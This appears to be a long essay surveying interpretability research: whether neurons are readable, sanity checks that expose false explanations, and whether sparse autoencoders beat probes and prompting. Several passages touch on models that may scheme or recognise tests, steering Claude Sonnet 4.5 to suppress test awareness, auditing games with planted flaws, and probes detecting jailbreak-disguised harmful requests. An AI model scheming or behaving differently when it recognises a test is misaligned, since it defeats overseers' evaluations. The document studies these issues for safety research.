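For several years, most interpretability researchers thought superposition gave them a technical reason to believe that the parts of a network can't be read separately. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but if the directions can overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with n. A layer with a few thousand neurons could then hold an enormous number of features. Training might settle on any of many almost equally good ways to arrange them, and the features that share a neuron would have nothing in common except that they seldom interfere with each other.

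Reading neurons one at a time may be pointless. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023), which presented a sparse autoencoder (SAE), said that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". If that is right, researchers would have to study the SAE instead, along with any errors it introduced, which could be large. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth of the computing power.

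OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes an attempt to avoid this complexity by training networks in which each neuron has only a few dozen connections, instead of the thousands in an ordinary network. For simple behaviours, the researchers found small, understandable circuits that were enough to produce the behaviour. Researchers who take this approach accept the pessimists' view of existing networks and hope to build ones that are easier to understand.

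### The 2026 challenge

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped convince the field that networks are tangled, said he had been wrong. He had worked with Chris Olah on *Zoom In*, the paper that described the neuron for cat faces and car fronts, and is now at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition, and that in most cases they can study a network's own neurons directly.

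The evidence Cammarata reinterprets includes a circuit that he and Olah found in 2019 in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. The network seemed to store a car feature across a set of unrelated dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no second published example with the right structure. He thinks the neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape they share, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

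He also retrained InceptionV1, in which almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the size and the training data the same but added architectural improvements that other researchers had since devised to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99% to 100% of those neurons are easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the right explanation, the smaller networks should have started to combine unrelated concepts in the same neuron. Instead, they learned coarser concepts. For example, one neuron covered many kinds of car, whereas a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds. This is the best evidence in the essay, because the two hypotheses predict different results, but it comes from one family of image models.

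For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. A neuron's positive and negative activations can mean different things, so the audit counts each sign separately, as a neuron pole. By its estimate, about 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Earlier results were far worse. In 2023 the median neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

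The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata thinks that neurons grow during training as a tree grows branches, a pattern he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might call these inputs unrelated. But a determined reader can probably also find a chain of associations between many inputs that the network did combine at random. Watching the neuron grow is a better safeguard against reading in such connections than labeling it afterwards.

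Cammarata acknowledges that the share changes with the threshold for ignoring weak activations, and says he included a number because early readers felt lost without one. The auditing tool also made some neurons look less clean than they were. It gave a neuron for the *Titanic* an unrelated second job because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. Africa, who summarised the essay in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026), calls it "highly speculative" that clean neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, which is the essay's most optimistic version.

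Goodfire also has money at stake. OpenAI has talked to the company about an acquisition or partnership, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But outsiders can check many of the results because the networks are open.

### Testing the neurons

Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to just a few of them. The paper reports three tests, one for each of three ways neurons might have proved unreadable.

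The first was that a neuron's influence might be spread across all its activations, weak and strong. For each token, the chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. The team kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the actual next token, by only 2.9%. These neurons therefore seem to have most of their effect when they are strongly active, which is also when they are easiest to describe.

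A 2.9% rise in loss may be larger than it sounds, because even the best possible model could not predict text perfectly and would still have some loss. Suppose the lowest possible loss is 1.7 and a model has reached 1.9. A 2.9% rise adds about 0.055, which is more than a quarter of the 0.2 gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss. Bushnaq made this point about SAEs and argued that researchers should convert a rise in loss into the equivalent amount of training computation. Nanda agreed but thought the conversion was hard to do in practice.

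Second, a neuron might have too many roles for a short description. The team traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped these connections into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron's main mode is about Colorado, and a rare second mode is about tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

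Finally, the descriptions might be too vague to predict anything. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a lenient test, since even a description as loose as "places in the American West" would separate most passages about Colorado from random text. In a harder test, the model had to simulate the neuron's activation on each token. When the team switched a neuron off and substituted the simulated values, this reversed 73% of the damage that could be reversed, at least where the activation was strong. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that they understood what those neurons respond to.

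All of this concerns mainly what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, asked what a neuron does to the model's output. Each layer of a language model adds to a running total that later layers read. On an input x, a neuron contributes

a(x) · w

where a(x) is its activation and w is a list of numbers that stays the same for every input. A neuron can therefore respond to many things, but it can only ever add more or less of the same w, or subtract it.

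One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, is active for a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the fourth Gospel, whose author is John. In both cases, it makes the token "John" more likely. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and an earlier automated description based on what activates it doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

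Together, these studies make it hard to argue that neurons are hopelessly tangled. Pessimists had relied on that claim to argue that nobody could read a network piece by piece, so they now need a different reason.

### From legible neurons to an understood model

Potts told *MIT Technology Review* that Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier, Newsroom America reports. Nanda found the work interesting but thought it did not significantly change the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

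Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Cammarata estimates the share of a model's parts that have a recognisable function, while Hilton estimates how much of the model's working anyone can explain. Someone could know what most of the parts do without knowing how they work together. Neither percentage is precise, and Hilton's can't be checked because there is no agreed unit of understanding.

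One reason for the gap is the number of parts at work. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss within 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's paper. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that every token passes through all their neurons. In each dense family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed was about 20 times as large.

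| Family | Sizes compared (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A set of 286,000 neurons contains about 41 billion pairs. The neurons in most pairs will have little to do with each other, and the most strongly activated neurons are not always the most important, so a better way of choosing neurons might need fewer of them. Even so, nobody could read a list that long for every token, however clear each entry was, though a person could search it for an answer to a particular question.

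The same study found that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the Qwen model's active neurons, not 7.8%, once the shared expert is counted. Every token passes through this expert as well as the experts that the router chooses, and Goodfire left it untouched. If all the neurons compete in a single ranking, 12% are enough. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens together, but inneratom-ai has not yet run that check on the model Goodfire used. Despite its title, the study doesn't test whether each neuron has a single job, which inneratom-ai plans to study separately. The inneratom-ai study credits the research group Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful to the model.

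Another obstacle is that neurons may matter in combination, and Cammarata grants that how much they do is still an open question. Language models also have attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and a catalogue of neurons doesn't explain what those layers do. Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem with a much smaller network. In 1986 biologists published the wiring diagram of a roundworm with 302 neurons, and decades later it still doesn't let anyone predict everything the worm will do. AI researchers are in a better position because they know the exact strength of every connection and can run the whole system at will, but they have millions of neurons to explain.

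The premise about edge cases also applies to rare behaviour. Loss is an average over a great deal of text, so an experiment that removes weak activations could delete the mechanism behind a one-in-a-million failure and barely change the loss. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the choice of text matters for the same reason. A good theory predicts what happens in new situations, and one simple test of an explanation is whether it tells people more about the model's behaviour than they could learn by reading the prompt. The post suggests trying Goodfire's methods on gibberish, on new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect the short descriptions to fail on inputs like these. If the descriptions held up,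 Hendrycks and Hiscott's third premise would be much weaker.

Two of the largest interpretability teams are no longer waiting for a complete account of how models work. Google DeepMind's team had changed course by the end of 2025, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained, and Anthropic's has since made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on December 3, Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models by decomposing them, but has shifted its priorities substantially towards work likely to help safety within 18 months. Lindsey's reasons concern urgency more than complexity. AI systems have already misbehaved in ways that need investigating, and newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes black-box monitoring less reliable.

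Individual neurons could be useful long before anyone understands how they all fit together. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap picked out individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in fine-tuned models.

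## Whether interpretability's explanations are true

A readable description of a neuron can still be wrong. Researchers often look at what activates part of a network and then think of a concept that covers it, which people are very good at doing. Critics suspect that many published explanations are plausible stories of this kind. They add that a false explanation is worse than none if anyone relies on it. A developer who doesn't know whether a model is deceptive will probably keep testing it, but one who believes that its "deception feature" is inactive may stop.

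Supporters of the field concede much of this. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers often report carefully selected examples, leave out failures and skip comparisons with simple alternatives. They also think the field pays more attention to whether people can understand an explanation than to whether it is faithful to the model, which rewards persuasiveness. Nobody knows what share of published explanations is false, because there are no known correct explanations of a large language model to check them against. Researchers have therefore tested the methods on systems that had learned nothing, or whose correct explanation they already knew.

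### How researchers caught false explanations

Saliency maps, an early case, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer, and people tended to judge them by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a map reflects what a network has learned, destroying what it learned should change the map. They replaced a trained image-recognition network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the maps at each stage. The maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed even after all the weights had been replaced. Plain gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed the test.

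The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that traces outlines without any trained network. A map that highlights a bird's outline seems to explain the answer "bird", whatever the network actually did. The team also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and some of the resulting maps still looked plausible. They give the example of a network that reads CT scans. If it were retrained on shuffled diagnoses and the explanation stayed the same, the explanation could not have been about how scans relate to diagnoses.

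*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that whether a method passes the 2018 test depends on the images. When pictures contained several objects but only one determined the right answer, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps for the trained network looked quite different from its maps for a random one. A method that fails the 2018 test can mislead, but not necessarily in every task.

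Language models have produced similar illusions. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran a large set of questions from the website Quora through BERT, an early language model from Google. The questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 in its last layer asked about the meaning of songs, so the neuron seemed to detect song titles. With sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron responded most to events with dates, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. With sentences from novels, it responded to people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

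The team then examined 25 neurons, 33 random directions in the space of activations, and 29 random sets of sentences. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, but for only 14% of the random sets. The patterns were therefore real, but they revealed little about the neurons, since random directions had them too. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection of text occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to resemble one another. What they share can depend on the collection, and it doesn't show what the direction itself represents.

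Some directions did keep their meaning across collections of text, and Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to check every interpretation on several collections. The neurons they studied were coordinates of BERT's summary of a whole sentence, whereas Goodfire has described neurons inside the layers, so the result doesn't refute Goodfire's descriptions.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with the weights replaced by random numbers. Another language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to judge which tokens activated that feature. In many settings, the descriptions from random networks scored about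 as well as those from trained ones. The test did not give high scores to everything, since scores fell almost to chance when the team fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token.

The descriptions from the random networks may well have been true. Even a random network passes on information about which word it received, and an SAE can find a feature for that word. Features became less tied to single tokens in the later layers of the trained models, but not in those of the random ones. The score measured whether a description was accurate, but people had taken it as evidence that the SAE had found something the model had learned.

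Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. They held either the directions of its features or the patterns that activate them at or near random values, and trained the rest. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 in a test of editing the model's behaviour, against 0.72 for ordinary SAEs. One version let each direction move up to about 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves room for real learning, so that comparison is weaker evidence against SAEs than it first appears. A separate experiment provides stronger evidence. The team built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the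 activations. The fourth recovered 43% of the features.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, as it ran three video games. Engineers know what every one of the chip's 3,510 transistors does, so the results could be checked. In one experiment, the researchers removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped some games and not others, because these transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that one game needed and another did not. A naive researcher might wrongly conclude from the same results that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor".

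Each of those removals was a perfectly controlled causal experiment, but the conclusion about what the transistor was for would still have been wrong. This is the most troubling of the results for mechanistic interpretability, which relies heavily on removing parts. However, the experiment tested a crude version of the method. Jonas and Kording suggest that the method would have worked better if they could have made the chip repeat one operation, and language-model researchers can often come close to that by choosing their prompts.

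### The dead salmon

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. Brain scans contain thousands of spots, and if each has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, 10,000 spots will give about ten false alarms. The researchers wanted to show what happens when an analysis doesn't correct for them.

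*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that an interpretability method can return an explanation even for a random network. A deeper problem, it argues, is that the evidence often fits several incompatible explanations equally well. Statisticians would say that the right explanation is not identifiable, which means that collecting more of the same evidence doesn't help to find it.

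This can happen when a researcher has only watched the network, because many rules fit what it did, as "song titles" fitted neuron 221 on the Quora questions. It can also happen when researchers intervene, because large networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Many different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network. Nobody can make such a list for a commercial model, so it is unclear how severe the problem is there.

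The remedy that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions the explanation is meant to answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, how large the errors are and which rival explanations remain. They should also compare the result with what the same method finds in networks that lack the mechanism. If B is the number of random networks and k is the number that yield an explanation at least as good as the real one, the chance of so good a result from a random network is estimated as

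p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

With 100 random networks, none of which does as well, p is 1/101, or about 1%.

Some familiar probe results look weaker when trained models are compared with random ones. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. In a small Pythia model, a probe could partly recover the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Much of that information was present before the first layer, in the numbers that represent each token, and the trained model was clearly ahead of random ones only by the final layers. Only the trained model's advantage over random ones can count as evidence that it builds a map of the world.

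Beating a random network is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges, and an explanation can pass it and still be false. But the test takes little computing, and some versions take no more than running the model once, so there is little excuse for leaving them out.

### Testing a claimed feature

Defenders of interpretability reply that, besides looking for patterns, they can intervene on the network, predict its behaviour on new inputs and compare their findings with random controls. Suppose a researcher claims that feature A in a language model represents Texas, and that the model uses it to name Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. If the claim is true, switching A off should make the model stop answering "Austin", while switching off a random feature of similar strength should have little effect. Switching A on when the question is about Oakland instead of Dallas should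 make the model answer "Austin" instead of "Sacramento".

Now suppose that the researcher switches A off and the model still answers "Austin". The claim looks false. But the model may have a second Texas feature, B, that is enough by itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through this case in abstract form. Let X be 1 if the city is in Texas and 0 if it is not. Both features copy X, and the model answers "Austin" if either is on:

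A = X, B = X, answer "Austin" if A = 1 or B = 1.

A common test of a circuit keeps the circuit and switches off everything else. A alone passes perfectly and so does B alone, so one team could publish A as the mechanism and another could publish B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle it, since they are the same size. Changing one feature at a time does:

| City in the sentence | Intervention | Model's answer | Prediction if only A matters | Prediction if only B matters |
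| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dallas | Switch A off | Austin | Not Austin | Austin |
| Dallas | Switch B off | Austin | Austin | Not Austin |
| Oakland | Switch A on | Austin | Austin | Not Austin |
| Oakland | Switch B on | Austin | Not Austin | Austin |

Each single-feature explanation is wrong for two of the four rows, and only the explanation with both features is right for all four. The experiment shows that A can produce the answer but that the model doesn't need A to produce it.

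It doesn't confirm that A means Texas, because every row would come out the same if A meant "the answer is Austin". To test which meaning is right, the researcher could ask for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. Switching on A in the Oakland version of that question should push the model towards "Houston" if A means Texas, but not if it means "the answer is Austin". Even then, A might also cover Oklahoma. In a real network, nobody knows in advance how many backup pathways there are or which interventions would expose them. An intervention can also work by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) discusses this illusion as a hazard of replacing activations.

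Predictions on new inputs catch a different set of mistakes. Barez and colleagues suggest showing people an explanation, asking them to predict what the model will do on inputs the researchers held back, and comparing them with people who had no explanation. The usefulness of the explanation is then

P(correct prediction with it) − P(correct prediction without it).

Anyone who concluded from the Quora sentences that neuron 221 detects song titles would have done badly on Wikipedia. However, studies with people are slow and expensive.

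The field does not yet meet these standards consistently. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judged four families of methods, including SAEs and probes, by whether their claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None clearly satisfied all three criteria. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits with reference circuits and found that the usual measure of faithfulness could rank a worse circuit above a better one. Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) added confidence intervals to intervention results and found that the data did not support some apparent differences between methods.

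### Are behavioural tests any safer?

Much of this criticism doesn't apply to direct training work, which needs fewer explanations. A developer who changes the training data and sees a model make fewer mistakes on new questions has learned something useful, even if their theory of why it worked is wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* grants that a benchmark measures something definite, namely how well a model performs on a given kind of input.

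A broader conclusion is harder to justify, because good scores can fit both the explanation that the model has stopped scheming and the explanation that it recognises our tests, just as A and B both fitted the model's answers. A sceptic who rejects a claimed deception feature for lack of proof should be equally reluctant to infer honesty from good behaviour in a test.

Some uses of interpretability don't depend on a true explanation of the model's internals. A probe that reliably flags harmful text it wasn't trained on is useful whatever its direction represents. The truth of the explanation matters more when researchers steer a model so that it no longer recognises a test, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because a side effect of the steering could cause some of the misbehaviour they find. Steering by the same amount along random directions is an obvious control, though it can't rule out every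 side effect. Auditing games are a stricter check on interpretability methods because the people who planted the flaw in the model know what it is.

The criticism is therefore strongest against funding explanations that nobody tests. It favours direct training when developers can measure the outcome that matters, but it is much less useful when they can't. In that case, evidence from inside the model and evidence from its behaviour can both be wrong, but often for different reasons, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than either alone. This does not hold if the researchers chose the explanation because it agreed with the behaviour.

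## Whether interpretability beats simpler methods at the same task

Even a true explanation may not be worth its cost. Suppose a company wants to know when people ask its chatbot for help with a crime. It could have a second language model read every request, train a probe on the chatbot's activations, or train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and search for a feature that represents criminal intent. If the SAE catches no more of these requests than the probe, the company has no reason to pay for it. According to this baseline argument, a more elaborate method adds nothing to a job that prompting, fine-tuning (further training on examples) or a plain probe does as well for less money.

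The conclusion depends on which simple method wins. Probes also use a model's internals, so when a probe beats an SAE, one kind of interpretability has worked better than another. The case for ignoring internals depends on how well prompting, fine-tuning and reading the model's output work.

### What an SAE learns to do

Most of the comparisons concern SAEs, because interpretability researchers put so much effort into them. If x̂ is the copy that an SAE builds of the activations x, and f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on are the strengths of its features, the standard training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over many tokens:

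‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the real activations and the copy. The second term is the penalty that keeps most features off. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the copy less accurate. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the K strongest features for each token.

Researchers often judged a new SAE by how well it reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. That score doesn't measure whether the features are meaningful or useful, and improving it can make them less so. Suppose a model represents "US state" and "Texas" as two directions at right angles, each of length 1, and both are active with strength 1 whenever a text mentions Texas. If the SAE's training penalty is λ times the total strength of its active features, an SAE with those two features has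 a penalty of 2λ. If its "Texas" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, that feature alone can give the same perfect copy with a strength of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ. The "US state" feature then stays off for Texas, so anyone using it to detect mentions of states will miss Texas. Researchers call this feature absorption. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore warn that an inactive feature doesn't mean the information is absent.

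The objective also favours common features, though safety researchers often care about rare ones. Leaving out a feature that is active on one token in 100,000 raises an SAE's average error only a thousandth as much as leaving out an equally strong feature that is active on one token in 100. In the artificial data that Korznikov and colleagues built from known features, the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most frequent ones.

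Even with equally common features and the correct settings, three of their four SAE designs recovered almost nothing. One of them found 3 of the 3,200 features, although all three designs accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the activations. The fourth design, which keeps the K strongest features, recovered 99.9% of the features, but it had the right K. In another artificial experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues review, a design of this kind recovered 98.4% of the features with K set to 20 and 23.4% with K set to 50. Nobody knows the right K for a real language model, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the features the model uses. Several teams therefore tried SAEs on tasks where success is easier to measure.

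### Detecting a known property

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They tried to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. They expected SAEs to have an advantage because a probe on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples than a probe on thousands of raw activations. It should then work better on unfamiliar requests.

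The team trained its probes on 4,046 requests. Some were harmful requests inside a jailbreak, such as an instruction to play a role. Others only looked harmful, such as questions about how many words a dangerous instruction contained. The hardest test used different datasets, two new jailbreaks and new harmless disguises, such as asking the model to repeat a text in capital letters. The team measured the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

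The plain linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and 0.999 on unfamiliar kinds. Single SAE features fit even the training examples poorly. Probes that combined about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which lowered the AUC by about 0.002 on familiar requests and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had evidently discarded information that mattered mostly for unfamiliar requests.

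Smith and colleagues couldn't tell why the SAE was a poor detector of harmful intent. The SAE may have failed to find the model's concept of harmful intent, or the model may have no single concept of it, in which case the SAE could be working as designed.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on 113 tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, so their results are less likely to depend on one unrepresentative task. The probes had to decide, for example, whether a name belonged to a basketball player or whether a headline had been on the front page. The team also made the tasks harder by limiting the training data, unbalancing the two classes, corrupting the labels or changing the kind of text in the test. If SAE features are closer to the concepts that people care about, they should help most when the data are scarce or misleading.

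Comparing the best of many SAE probes with one baseline would favour SAEs, because the best of many attempts is partly lucky. Kantamneni and colleagues instead imagined a practitioner who already has five ordinary methods and asked what SAE probes would add:

gain = AUC(best method, with SAE probes available) − AUC(best method, without them)

The practitioner picks the method that scores best on one set of examples and measures its AUC on another, so the gain can be negative. With plenty of clean data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. The conclusion was the same when data was scarce or unbalanced. For corrupted labels and unfamiliar text, the team compared an SAE probe directly with an ordinary one, and the SAE probe again had no consistent advantage.

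One feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase at all. The label did not specify English.

An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting misuse related to biology. Its probes used the highest value of each feature anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last token. When they pooled features in the same way, SAE probes beat the last-token baseline on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. They then replaced that baseline with a probe that reads the whole prompt and learns how much weight to give each token, and SAE probes won on only 8.7% of datasets. More than half of the apparent advantage had come from using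 a baseline that read only one token.

### Steering towards a chosen concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for both detection and steering. One co-author, Potts, defended interpretability against its sceptics later that year, so this criticism came from within the field. The team took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features, which should have favoured SAEs. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. The detection test included difficult cases, such as texts that used a related word in another sense.

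For steering, each method had to make a Gemma 2 model bring the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

3/(1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0. A fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge therefore scores 0 if the user asked for a pasta recipe and didn't get one.

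| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

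LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1, which the team invented, learns one direction for both detection and steering. Difference in means is much simpler. It takes the average activations on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it.

The two SAE rows differ greatly on detection. Most of the deficit disappeared when the team chose the feature using the training examples instead of its label. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the SAEs' failure. However, a classifier that only counted words did about as well, which suggests that the wording of the texts, which a language model wrote, made the concepts easy to detect. Better detection also didn't bring better steering, since the linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE.

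Prompting had an advantage in the steering test, because developers train these models to follow instructions and mentioning a topic is an easy instruction to follow. Prompting may do much worse when no instruction can produce the desired change. To test Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, Anthropic's researchers had to suppress the model's recognition that it was being tested, and asking the model to stop suspecting a test is unlikely to work as well.

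Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled SAE features by matching them with the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A feature that was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. With the new labels, SAE steering came close to AxBench's score for LoRA on several sites, although prompting still did better.

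This is good evidence that AxBench underrated SAE features, but it doesn't show that SAEs match fine-tuning as a practical tool. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so they tested concepts that the SAE represented well. A developer usually starts with the concept and may not find a matching feature. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model, which makes it less useful in a product than in research.

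In another 2026 comparison, using SAEs gave worse results. The task in CLaS-Bench, a test that Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalysed, was to make an open Llama model answer in a chosen language. Difference in means scored 84.5 out of 100 when applied to the raw activations and 42.3 when applied to SAE features. The two versions used different layers of the model, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues also mention an intervention on a small model's sentiment circuits. It improved the model's classification of sentences by 37 points with one prompt and by 3 with another, so testing with a single prompt can overstate how well a method works.

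### Gemini and the shutdown script

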